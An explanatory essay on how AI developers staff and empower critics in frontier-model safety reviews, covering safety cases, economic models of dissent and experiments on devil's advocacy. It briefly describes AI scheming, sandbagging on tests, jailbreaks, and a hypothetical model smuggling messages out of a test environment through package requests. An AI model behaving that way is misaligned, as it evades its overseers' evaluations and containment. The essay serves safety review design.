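# Staffing and design of red-team and dissent roles in AI safety reviews

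## What critics do in an AI safety review

In a safety review, an AI developer decides whether a model is safe enough for the next step, which may be further training, use by the company's own staff, or release to the public. The stakes are highest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, because they might help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen, or might act against their developer's intentions. Most people in a review are working towards approval. They built the model and have a launch date, and some of them write the document that explains why the launch is safe. A critic is anyone who challenges that explanation, whether or not they were appointed to do so.

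### From test results to a decision

A review usually begins with evaluations. Testers give the model tasks that measure what it can do, such as finding flaws in software, and whether it tends to cheat when it has the chance. Someone then has to interpret the scores. If a model completes four out of ten hacking tasks, for example, they have to explain in a safety case or risk report what that implies about attacks on real companies.

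A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The format spread through energy, petrochemicals and transport after a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when people complained that design rulebooks did not push companies to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough"; in the paper's sketch, the yearly chance of an event that kills a thousand people or more must be below one in ten million. The argument explains why the model meets the objective, for instance because it lacks the ability to cause such an event. The evidence includes evaluation results and reports from outside testers. The scope states the conditions under which the case holds, such as who has access to the model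 and how much it may improve before the developer must write a new case. The developer bears the burden of proof, so a reader should assume that the system is unsafe until convinced by the argument.

A risk report is looser than a safety case. The developer assesses the risks its models pose and the safeguards against them, and can end with an estimate of the risk without defending one central claim of safety. Both documents can be long. When researchers at Anthropic published sketches of safety cases, they noted that a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages.

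Buhl and colleagues propose a process for a developer's own use in which one team writes the safety case, a separate team reviews it, and the company's leadership decides. The work continues after release. For example, if the case depends on the model refusing a certain share of dangerous requests, the developer should keep measuring that share and reopen the case when somebody finds a new jailbreak (a way of wording requests to get around the refusals).

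Practice is some way behind this. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called for structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues, but treated full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express, in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, noted that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment. Two months later, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI described a safety review as the condition for moving a model from research to staff use, and from there to release.

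### The critics

A red team plays the adversary. The name goes back to Kriegsspiel, a table-top war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. American planners at the RAND Corporation later used red for the Soviet Union. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces this history and argues that the practice became narrower when it was applied to AI. Red teams used to question a plan from its conception, while most AI red teams now look for inputs that make a finished model misbehave. A red team can also challenge a safeguard or the argument that a system is safe.

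An argument reviewer reads the safety case and asks whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. An internal auditor checks whether the company followed its own rules and whether the reviewers saw what they needed to see. Auditors normally report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they check.

A devil's advocate offers assigned dissent, arguing against the plan because the role requires it. Israeli intelligence set up a devil's advocate unit, *Ipcha Mistabra*, after it failed to foresee the Yom Kippur War of 1973. Majumdar and colleagues explain that the "tenth man", who must disagree whenever nine colleagues agree, is partly a film's invention. An employee who objects without being asked offers sincere dissent. She believes the case is wrong, and she may know some detail that never reached the official reviewers.

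Outside assessors, who do not work for the developer, include staff of government institutes and of non-profit organisations such as METR, which has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. Others are researchers who can use only what the company has published. An outside assessor can also write what Buhl and colleagues call a "risk case", which argues that a system is dangerous, so that whoever decides can weigh it against the developer's argument for safety, known as a safety case.

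Critics are independent when the reviewed team has no control over their pay, promotion, budget, information or conclusions, and few critics meet all of these conditions. An assessor who takes no money from the developer but sees only the files the developer selects is not fully independent. An ethics board is more independent than an internal safety team, but Buhl and colleagues observe that it may have less time and less hands-on knowledge of the models.

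### Attacking a model and attacking an argument

Someone who attacks a model tries to make it do something harmful. One transcript in which the model produces a working cyberweapon proves that it can, and reviewers don't have to agree on a theory first. The attacker needs ingenuity, technical skill and knowledge of the field in which the harm would occur. A failed attack is harder to interpret. The model may be robust, the attackers may not have been good enough, or the model may have been sandbagging (performing below its real ability during the test).

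An argument reviewer can succeed without making the system fail. A public example concerns a safety case that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the company's leading models. They argued that the model could not do severe harm by scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. They reasoned that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a working awareness of its own situation to do such harm, and that tests indicated Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

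A red team would naturally focus on the tests and try to coax more stealth out of the model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) also questions the tests, but its most interesting challenge is to the first step of the argument, that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed bad code, sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Neither company's staff hid anything. If harm on that scale needs only access to the right system and a lapse in ordinary checks, DeepMind's conclusion would not follow even if every test result were correct.

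Knight Capital is the weaker of the two examples because its loss falls short of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which they set at losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties. Both events were also accidents, whereas the DeepMind argument was about deliberate harm. But a system with the same access could do on purpose what a careless update did by mistake. DeepMind's researchers had also supported the disputed step with little more than a short analogy to the oversight of human employees. The objection shows that the case needed a better reason for calling Gemini safe, but it does not show that Gemini was dangerous.

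Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues reviewed a safety case with the declared aim of showing that the system was not safe, because they believed that people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that confirms it. The six of them had backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and evaluation, and some had never worked on a safety case before. Each read the document alone before the group discussed it, to guard against group-think. They listed "defeaters", which are reasons that would undermine a claim if true, and built three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that an essential part of the original fails. None of this required skill at breaking into systems. They also graded how strongly the evidence supported each claim. For example, they judged that the stealth tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did not reliably show top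 human-level stealth on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use.

Critics who only review a safety plan's arguments can miss false claims. A reader with no experience of attacking networks, for instance, may accept the claim that "the test environment is isolated" when it is false. Some critics therefore run experiments as well as review arguments. Anthropic's stress-testing team experiments on models to find out where the company's evaluations and safety plans could fail.

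### The test environment that may not be sealed

In a hypothetical case, a company is two weeks from releasing a model with strong hacking skills. Its safety team has tested the model with the safeguards switched off, and writes in the safety case that the model contacted no outside computer during the tests. The team relies on logs from the main network gateway, which it considers sufficient because it believes the test environment cannot reach the internet. One engineer doubts that the environment is isolated. The test machines download programming packages from an internal server, and she remembers that the server fetches any package it lacks from the public internet. The model might be able to send messages out by hiding them in its package requests, though she has not shown that it can. A proper test would take three days and interrupt the evaluations that are still running.

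By 2026 this was a common worry. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, in eWeek, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models reached real organisations during evaluations. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI advised red-teaming every service a model could touch in training, and gave an internet cache as an example.

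What can the engineer do? That depends on her formal power, and the possibilities form a ladder with five rungs.

A critic with the lowest level of authority may comment in the margin of the safety case. The team may fix the passage, answer her or carry on without doing either. The executive who approves the release may never learn about the comment.

When critics have a right to a written reply, the team must answer their objections before the decision, and the company keeps an objection record, which logs each objection, the reply, who made the decision and on what grounds. If a critic asks a specific question about a server, "We are confident in our isolation" looks inadequate, but "We turned off outside fetching in March, and here is the configuration" might settle the question in ten minutes.

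If a critic is not satisfied with the reply to her objection, a right to escalate lets her take the objection past the safety team to the executive, a committee or the board. They must consider it but need not agree, so her power is still advisory.

The power to delay lets her hold the release for the three days that the test needs, whether or not anyone believes her. OpenAI adopted a similar rule for alerts about its models' behaviour. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company expects its teams to pause an activity when an alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. But the rule only covers how teams respond to a monitoring system, and does not give an individual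 engineer the right to pause work over a hunch about a package server.

The strongest power a critic can have is to forbid a release, which then waits until she withdraws her objection or someone at a higher level overrules her. Nuclear regulators have a similar power, since a company gets no licence until the regulator approves its safety case. This power looks excessive for one employee with an untested suspicion, since a three-day delay would be long enough to test it. It would matter if the test confirmed the leak, the repair took two months, and the executive wanted to launch anyway.

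### Formal power and real influence

A critic's formal authority does not determine how much influence they have. A senior engineer with a reputation for being right can stop a launch with a comment, but a committee with a veto can receive three hundred pages the evening before its meeting and approve them with little scrutiny.

Critics also need time. The outside review of DeepMind's case took six people about one day a week for three months, or nearly eighty working days, and produced a single round of comments. The same six people working full time for the two weeks before the hypothetical release would have sixty. Insiders might go faster, because Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues spent some of their time reconstructing material that DeepMind had not published. They say that if they had been in close contact with the developer, they might have sent the case back early and asked for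 what was missing. Even so, a company that hands over the complete case only two weeks before launch limits how deep the criticism can go.

The decision-maker's understanding matters as much. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that a safety case may no longer show that anybody understands the risks, now that teams write under time pressure and AI tools can produce coherent documents that no human has thought through. They propose that the decision-maker sign a statement of personal understanding and show that she can explain the case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. She should also record what she does not understand and whether it matters. They devised tests for these abilities but had not yet tried them on anyone, so it is unknown whether a busy executive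 would pass them, or take them at all. In the invented company, an executive who cannot explain what else in the safety case fails if the package server is open cannot weigh the engineer's objection, whatever the engineer's rank.

Giving critics more power does not make them more competent. Buhl and colleagues suggest that new review bodies should only give advice at first, and start making decisions once they have the staff and experience to review a case well.

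The engineer's experience raises the three main questions in designing any such review. The first is who should criticise, since it was only by luck that the safety case reached someone who knew about the package server. The second is what power she should have, since a three-day delay does little harm if she is right but becomes a nuisance if every colleague can demand one. The third is how a company can tell her objection from those that would hold up a launch and find nothing, and make sure that she, or the next person with a doubt, is still willing to speak.

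## Economic models of critics' incentives and power

Since the 1990s, economists have studied whom a decision-maker should ask for criticism and how much power to give the critics. They write down what each person in an organisation wants and knows, then work out how each would behave. Such a model shows only that its conclusions follow from its assumptions. The economists below had firms, courts and governments in mind, so an AI developer has to check which of their assumptions hold in its own safety reviews.

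### Why a critic would look for flaws

Searching for flaws is hard work, and a manager often can't tell how hard a critic has searched. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask how to pay for such a search. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, restate their setup, which carries over to an AI system in a limited trial. The company withdraws the system if it has evidence only against it, releases it to everyone if it has evidence only in favour, and continues the trial if it has both or neither. Someone who searches for one kind of evidence bears a cost K and finds it with probability x. Effort and evidence are hard to verify in a contract, so the company pays a bonus that depends on the decision.

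Suppose the company hires one person to search both sides and pays her a bonus if the trial ends, whichever way the decision goes. Let x, the chance that a search succeeds, be 30%, an invented figure. One search gives her a 30% chance of the bonus. Two searches raise that to 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%, because conflicting findings cancel out and she earns the bonus only if exactly one search succeeds. The second search costs K, the same as the first, but adds only 12 percentage points, so she will run it only if the bonus is at least K/0.12, or about 8.3K.

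If the company instead hires two advocates and pays each only if the decision goes her way, each has a 21% chance of winning (30% that she finds evidence, times 70% that her opponent doesn't), so a bonus of about 4.8K is enough. On average the company pays 2K for the two searches instead of 3.5K. This is the economic case for having one group argue for release and another argue against it.

Serious flaws may be much rarer than this. If 5% of systems have one and a critic finds it 70% of the time, her search succeeds in only 3.5% of reviews. Her bonus would have to be at least 29 times the cost of the search, and she would usually do the work and get no bonus. A bonus that large would also tempt her to invent objections. Dewatripont and Tirole exclude this by assuming that nobody can forge or conceal evidence, but that assumption does not fit an AI developer. The engineer who doubted the package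 server has no hard evidence yet, and an executive may not be able to tell her doubt from an invented one. Her pay may also discourage her from objecting, because if she owns shares in the company, she may profit from the release she is supposed to criticise.

Beniers and colleagues add timing. If both advocates search at once and one finds evidence early, the other can at best return the decision to the status quo. That second advocate will stop searching unless the company pays for that outcome too, and then it sometimes pays people who have found nothing. The company can avoid part of this expense if the critic starts after the safety team has finished, because it can then base her bonus on what the team found. But working in turn takes longer, and if the launch date is fixed, each side gets less time to search.

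A company may not need bonuses if its critic already cares about the outcome. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of this work, concludes that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) studies an adviser who receives no bonus. She wants the same result as the decision-maker but disagrees about the facts.

In an AI review, the unknown fact could be how dangerous a system is, and the decision could be how strictly to restrict it. The executive and the adviser each lose the square of the gap between the actual restrictions and those the true danger calls for. The executive initially estimates the danger at 0 and the adviser at μ. Both then give a test result the same weight ρ, which is higher the more informative the result is, so their disagreement shrinks from μ to (1 − ρ)μ.

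If ρ is one half, persuasion halves the gap between an adviser and the executive. The adviser's loss from the disagreement is the square of that gap. If she starts 2 units away, her loss falls from 4 to 1, a gain of 3. If she starts 1 unit away, her loss falls from 1 to a quarter, a gain of only three quarters. An adviser who agreed with the executive from the start would gain nothing from persuasion. Che and Kartik conclude that advisers search harder the more they disagree.

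An adviser known to be a worrier also searches harder because the executive is suspicious of her silence. If she reports nothing, the executive may guess that she found something reassuring and hid it, and may then loosen the restrictions further. The suspicion is justified, because an adviser in this model does hide some of the results that would move the decision away from her own view. If effort were fixed, the executive would therefore do best with an adviser who shared the executive's view and disclosed everything. Che and Kartik prove that when the adviser chooses her effort, some disagreement is better than none, because a slight difference of opinion causes very little hiding and the extra effort outweighs it.

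If everyone can see the results, critics can't hide them but still have a motive to persuade. A developer could come close to this by automatically logging every test, including those that found nothing. It could then hire people who disagree more strongly without losing as much information.

The assumption of shared goals is doubtful in an AI company. One engineer may give a higher estimate than her boss of the chance that a system will help someone make a pathogen. Another may accept the boss's estimate but be unwilling to take that much risk for revenue. Only the first expects a good test to change the boss's mind. When Che and Kartik let preferences differ as well as opinions, they find that only the difference of opinion creates a motive to persuade. In one of their numerical examples, a decision-maker does worse with an adviser who has the same opinion but slightly different preferences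 than with one who shares both.

### Who really decides

A critic who has found a problem still needs someone to act on it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss can always overrule her subordinate, but she won't if he knows much more than she does and their aims are similar enough.

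An executive learns enough to choose for herself with probability E, and the team does with probability e. If she is informed, she picks what she prefers. If only the team is informed, she accepts its proposal, so the team has real authority with probability (1 − E)e. If the team is informed 90% of the time and the executive 20%, the team decides in 72% of cases, even though she signs every approval. If she studies the case more closely and E rises to 60%, the team's share drops to 36%.

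In Aghion and Tirole's model, supervision discourages effort because a team that expects its boss to overrule it gains less from investigating. A firm can therefore profit from giving managers too much to supervise, since overloaded managers interfere less and their subordinates show more initiative. That may suit a product team, but an overloaded executive in a safety review will approve cases she doesn't understand.

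Urgency has a similar effect. The sooner a rival product will make the new one obsolete, the less time the boss spends checking the proposal before she accepts it. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors and outside thesis examiners who get involved only once the documents arrive usually have to approve them. They also suggest, without modeling it formally, that a subordinate whose project wouldn't suit his boss might submit it late to escape scrutiny. A boss who understood this would give late proposals more attention. By the same logic, a safety case that arrives the night before the meeting deserves a closer reading than one that arrived a month earlier.

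In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed boss approves her subordinate's proposal because she prefers it to doing nothing. That assumption fails for a frontier system if a flawed release could do far more harm than a delay. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider the case where one of the possible projects would cause a loss. The boss can then withhold approval until the subordinate shows her hard evidence that the proposed project is not the harmful one. A safety case in which the developer bears the burden of proof works the same way.

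They also find that a subordinate whose aims differ from his boss's may keep information from her, since a better-informed boss overrules him more often. A safety team could withhold information from a strict reviewer for the same reason, so the reviewer is in a stronger position if she can open the team's files herself.

Economic models disagree about whether a critic would search harder if she had the final say. Aghion and Tirole find that delegating the decision increases a subordinate's effort, because nobody can overrule him. Che and Kartik find the opposite for an adviser whose opinion differs from the decision-maker's. The models differ in what happens when nobody has learned anything. In Aghion and Tirole's model, neither side would then start a project, so it doesn't matter who has authority. In Che and Kartik's, whoever has authority follows her existing opinion. A worried critic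 with a permanent veto could therefore block a release without running any tests, but she would need evidence if she had to convince an executive.

Che and Kartik advise the decision-maker to keep the authority to decide and to choose an adviser who disagrees with her slightly. Their model assumes that she weighs all evidence rationally, but an executive with a launch date may ignore evidence, which would leave the critic little reason to look for it. A temporary hold on the release that expires unless the critic finds evidence of a problem would give the critic both time to run a test and a reason to run it. The rule for what happens when there is no evidence also affects the incentives of people who favor release. If a release goes ahead unless someone has proved it dangerous, a safety team that already believes the system is safe has little reason to test it.

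If a company needs a critic's work, she can influence its decisions without having the right to make them. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009), in *Optimal Dissent in Organizations*, model an informed decision-maker who selects a project and an implementer, possibly less informed, who carries it out. Both have favourite projects. If a director and her engineers all want to launch a product, she can count on their enthusiasm whatever the tests found. If the engineers are sceptical, she has more reason to follow the evidence, and her choice is more credible to them when she does. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar find that dissent has both these benefits but reduces the implementer's motivation.

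The model's implementer is a poor match for most critics in an AI company. A red teamer who doubts a system rarely has to carry out its launch, and the company can launch it without her enthusiasm. She may also know more about the flaw than the executive does, whereas in the model the decision-maker is better informed. The argument fits better when the doubters are the engineers who must run the release. In a separate paper on banks, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar give a risk manager the right to refuse a trader's choice of asset, which is closer to the role of a safety reviewer who can block a launch.

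### What a false alarm costs

If a critic is wrong too often, her objections stop being worth a delay. How often is too often depends on how common flaws are, how many she catches and how often she objects to a sound system. The figures below are illustrative, because nobody has measured these rates for AI safety reviews.

Suppose 5% of systems have a serious flaw, and a critic flags 70% of the flawed systems and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 systems, she flags 35 of the 50 that are flawed and 95 of the 950 that are sound. A flag therefore raises the probability of a flaw from 5% to 35/130, or about 27%. Let p be this probability, L the loss from a flawed release and D the loss from a delay. If the delay always lets the company find and repair the flaw, holding the release avoids an expected loss of pL but causes a loss of D. Holding is therefore worthwhile when L is more than D/p,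 which is about 3.7 times D in this example.

If the critic flags 40% of sound systems, she still catches 35 flaws but raises 380 false alarms.

| | 10% false alarms | 40% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Systems flagged, out of 1,000 | 130 | 415 |
| Probability of a flaw after a flag | 27% | 8% |
| Holding pays if a flawed release costs more than | 3.7 times the delay | 11.9 times the delay |
| Probability of a flaw without a flag | 1.7% | 2.6% |
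| Holding pays even without a flag above | 58 times the delay | 39 times the delay |

Even the first critic is wrong in nearly three flags out of four, but acting on her flags can still be worthwhile. A company that dismissed her for "crying wolf" would be judging her by the wrong standard, because the value of a hold depends on its cost and the harm it might prevent. If each day of delay costs $1 million, a three-day hold after her flag is worthwhile when a flawed release would cost more than about $11 million. For a 60-day hold, the threshold is about $223 million. If the critic's false-alarm rate is 40%, the threshold for a three-day hold is about $36 million. Weak evidence can therefore justify the power to stop a release for a few days, while a long hold needs better evidence or a greater danger.

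The bottom row of the table applies to the worst dangers. If a flawed release would do a thousand times as much harm as a delay, the company should hold it for further testing even when the critic raises no objection. Her opinion changes the decision only when the stakes fall between the two thresholds, and more false alarms narrow that range.

If further testing during a delay finds the flaw only half the time, the multiples after a flag double to about 7.4 and 23.7. The result also depends on whose losses the executive counts. Suppose a delay costs the company $100 million, and a flawed release would cost the company $200 million and the public another $800 million. The total loss is ten times the cost of the delay, which is above 7.4, so the first critic's flag should stop the release. An executive who counts only the company's losses gets a multiple of two and launches.

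Making objections harder to raise can reduce false alarms, but the critic may then catch fewer than 70% of flaws. Asking critics for reasons may work better. Argyres and Mui, in *Rules of engagement, credibility and the political economy of organizational dissent*, use game theory to argue that logic-based and balanced rules can draw out useful dissent while limiting opportunism. Such rules depend on someone who can judge the quality of an objection.

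### Reviewers who miss the same flaws

A second reviewer should catch some of the flaws the first one missed, but how many depends on how often the two miss the same ones. Suppose, for illustration, that each misses 30% of flaws. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 19.5%. Out of 100 flawed systems, the second reviewer therefore catches 21 of the first reviewer's 30 misses in the independent case, but only 10 or 11 in the correlated case.

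A much weaker second reviewer could do as well as the like-minded one. If that reviewer misses 65% of flaws, independently of what the first reviewer misses, the two together also miss 0.3 × 0.65, or 19.5%. A company may therefore do better to add a mediocre evaluator who understands networks than another excellent one from the same team.

Agreement between reviewers is also less informative when they think alike. Suppose two reviewers each have the 10% false-alarm rate from before, and 5% of systems are flawed. If their errors are independent and both flag a system, the probability that it is flawed is about 72%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 on both sound and flawed systems, that probability is only about 36%, not far above the 27% after a single flag.

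When either reviewer can hold a release, independence increases false alarms. Two independent reviewers wrongly flag 19% of sound systems, compared with 14.5% for the correlated pair. Requiring both to object would avoid most false alarms, but independent reviewers would both flag only 49% of flawed systems. A company could let either reviewer call a short hold, but require agreement from both, or a test result, before a long hold.

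Reviewers' judgments can become correlated because they trained in the same field, relied on the same test results or read each other's comments before forming a view. Reading a safety case alone before discussing it, as DeepMind's outside reviewers did, removes only the last of these causes. Hiring reviewers with different opinions doesn't remove the other two. Che and Kartik assume that all advisers have the same ability to investigate, so disagreement in their model affects only how hard advisers search and what they share. An optimist and a pessimist from the same evaluation team may disagree about how dangerous a system is while both assume that the test environment has no route to the internet.

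## Experiments on assigned and sincere dissent

In the economists' models, hard evidence carries the same weight whether the critic believes her case or argues it because the company pays her to. Psychologists have tested something close to that assumption by giving small groups a decision to make and varying where the disagreement comes from. The experiments support the claim that an appointed critic helps a group less than a person who really disagrees, though she usually helps more than having no critic at all. Many readers have gone further and concluded that appointed critics are useless. Varol (2018), for example, tells organisations that appointing a devil's advocate sounds great in theory but doesn't work.

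### Appointed critics against no critics

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups of business students use one of three procedures to work out recommendations for a company in a case study. In the consensus groups, members talked until they agreed. In the devil's advocacy groups, half the members drew up a plan with its assumptions, and the other half attacked it until the group had a revision that everybody could accept. In the dialectical inquiry groups, the critics had to build a rival plan on opposite assumptions before the two sides debated. In a safety review, devil's advocates would criticize the safety case, while critics using dialectical inquiry would write their own risk case.

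Both kinds of conflict led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were happier, accepted the decision more readily, and were more eager to keep working together.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that groups that argued did significantly better than the average of their own members, while consensus groups did not. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, compared the three methods over time among fast-rising middle managers whose work was strategic planning. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, the two conflict procedures, again outperformed consensus. Managers are a better stand-in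 for a review committee than students are.

Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier laboratory work found, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who didn't. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk) reports that past research favoured both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry over "nonconflictual, expert-based approaches", in which decision-makers get an expert's recommendation that nobody contests. An executive who reads a safety case with no critique attached is in much the same position.

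It remains unclear whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex planning task and found that, contrary to the 1986 result, the devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions, though they took longer to finish their plans. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), which used a business game with students and experienced managers, dialectical inquiry gave the best long-term position and left participants most satisfied. Schweiger and Finger (1984) had already seen signs that the order of the arguments could change the outcome, and they doubted that earlier studies had set up either method properly. Much of that earlier work used a task in which people learn to predict an outcome from several cues, which is quite different from planning.

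Some of the gain may also come from a second pass rather than from opposition, since a group with a built-in critic goes over its plan at least twice. This hardly matters to a company deciding whether to appoint a critic, because appointing one provides both. It matters more if the company is considering a cheaper substitute, such as a compulsory revision.

### Why believing it makes a difference

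The evidence for sincere dissent comes largely from the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues, who published two experiments in 2001. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the set-up of the first. Each participant read arguments about a compensation case from what appeared to be three other people, all programmed by the experimenters. Two of the three agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. The third, person B, either agreed too or argued for a high figure. When B disagreed, the participant believed either that B was sincere or that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate, but B's arguments were the same in both cases. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case.

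The devil's advocate mostly prompted people to think up more support for the view they already held. The sincere dissenter was better at getting them to think in new directions. Both made the same arguments, so argument quality can't explain the difference.

In the second experiment by Nemeth and her colleagues, some groups knew that the devil's advocate privately agreed with the position she had to argue, some knew that she disagreed, and some didn't know her view. This time the researchers measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with. The sincere dissenter did better than all three kinds of advocate, including the one who believed her own case.

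That last comparison counts against the obvious remedy of appointing a devil's advocate who truly doubts the system. Her colleagues would know that she'd have argued the same way whatever she thought, so they would learn little from her belief. A red teamer is told to look for failures but is free to report that she found nothing serious, so her objections carry information that a devil's advocate's don't. Nemeth's experiments didn't include such a role, so it would be a mistake to apply their result to every assigned critic.

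One of three proposed explanations for the gap between assigned and sincere dissent is that disagreement widens the search for information. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey tested this in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) with 201 employees and managers from businesses and public bodies. They formed three-person groups whose members either all favoured the same option beforehand or were split two to one, had some groups of each kind use devil's advocacy, and looked at what further information the groups requested. Like-minded groups tend to request information that supports their preferred option. A real split did more to prevent this than devil's advocacy did, partly because it left people less confident that they were right. Someone who only acts out a doubt gives colleagues less reason to doubt their own views.

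Another explanation is that people suspect the dissenter of playing a role. In an interview for Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that "you can't argue with the person who's pretending". Colleagues can ask a sincere dissenter why she holds her view, offer her a reason to change her mind and see whether she does, but they can't do this with someone who is playing a role. People assigned to dissent can also struggle to make the case. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people who had to argue against their own beliefs found it difficult and made shallower, less persuasive points. Nemeth's scripts removed this handicap, so the gap between assigned and sincere dissent could be wider outside the laboratory than in the 2001 experiments.

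The last explanation is that listening to a devil's advocate relieves the group, which feels it has heard the other side and can go ahead with a clear conscience. This would fit the finding that advocates made people think of more reasons for their original view, but it is only an interpretation, because the experiments recorded thoughts and solutions and did not measure relief. If it is right, assigning a devil's advocate could do harm in a safety review by making a shaky approval look well tested.

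The two lines of research used different measures, which may explain why they seem to conflict. Varol reports little difference in original thinking between groups with an appointed advocate and groups with no dissenter, while the strategy experiments scored plans and the assumptions behind them. An appointed critic may well get a group to repair its plan without getting anyone to think of a different one. Such repair would help a safety case with a gap in its evidence, but it would do less for a case such as DeepMind's, where the outside reviewers doubted the first step of the argument.

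Later researchers tend to cite the 2001 result rather than try to replicate it. Several of the studies of AI critics below give it as a reason for trying a machine in the role, but none repeats the comparison between a human advocate and a sincere dissenter. The 2002 experiment, which used working adults and a different measure, provides some support. Even so, much confident management advice is based on a small number of experiments.

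### Facts that only one person holds

In Nemeth's experiments, everyone read the same case. A safety review is often closer to what psychologists call a hidden profile, in which each member of a group holds different facts and the group can identify the best choice only by combining them. In the hypothetical company described earlier, the safety team has the gateway logs and one engineer remembers how the package server works, but these facts are alarming only when somebody puts them together.

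Groups spend their time on facts that everyone already knows and settle early on whichever option those facts favour. The original hidden-profile experiment, by Stasser and Titus in 1985, found no benefit from disagreement, although researchers had hoped it would help. Some later studies did find a benefit, but they had given the dissenter all the information, so they could not show whether the group gained from her dissent or from her greater knowledge.

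Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, gave 135 three-person groups a personnel case with four candidates and distributed the facts so that no member could identify the best one alone. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong favourite hardly ever chose the best candidate. Groups whose members initially disagreed chose the best candidate significantly more often, even when every member's favourite was wrong. They did better still if one member already preferred the best candidate.

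So a dissenter can help while being mistaken. Two people who disagree about a candidate have to give reasons, and the reasons bring out facts that only one person would otherwise have known. A company that judges its critics only by how often they are right will undercount what they contribute. The disagreement in the experiment was sincere, so the experiment doesn't show that an assigned critic would have the same effect. It does suggest asking an assigned critic to have each specialist state what she knows before anyone names a conclusion, which would directly address the problem of unshared facts.

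### Language models in the critic's role

A language model has no career or social standing to protect, which makes it an appealing candidate for the role of devil's advocate. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this idea using GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. In the experiment, 120 groups, usually of three people, predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Each group also received a prediction from a second, deliberately flawed AI system. The devil's advocate challenged either that prediction or the group's majority view, and it either asked a few questions at the start or took part throughout.

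Of the four versions, only the interactive one that challenged the AI's prediction made groups significantly more accurate than groups without an advocate. The gain was 0.135 on a standardised scale (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269, p = 0.047). This is weak evidence, because a standard correction for comparing four versions with the control would require a p-value below about 0.013. Challenging the majority, the classic task of a devil's advocate, had no clear effect. People in the most accurate condition also rated their own performance lowest and thought less of their teammates' information, so a company that chose its procedures by satisfaction survey would have rejected the most accurate one.

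Two larger experiments have since used language models as facilitators, with conflicting results. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports a preregistered study in which 1,475 people in 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event, with the relevant facts spread among each group's members. Groups shared more information when GPT-4o was the facilitator, but neither GPT-4o nor a human facilitator had a significant effect on the final choice.

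Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) obtained a much better result in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. Their 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three job candidates. In some groups, a version of GPT-5 followed the chat without knowing which candidate was best, and could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate when the group agreed too quickly. With the model, 52 of 92 groups (56.5%) chose the best candidate, compared with 15 of 46 (32.6%) without it. It made no difference whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

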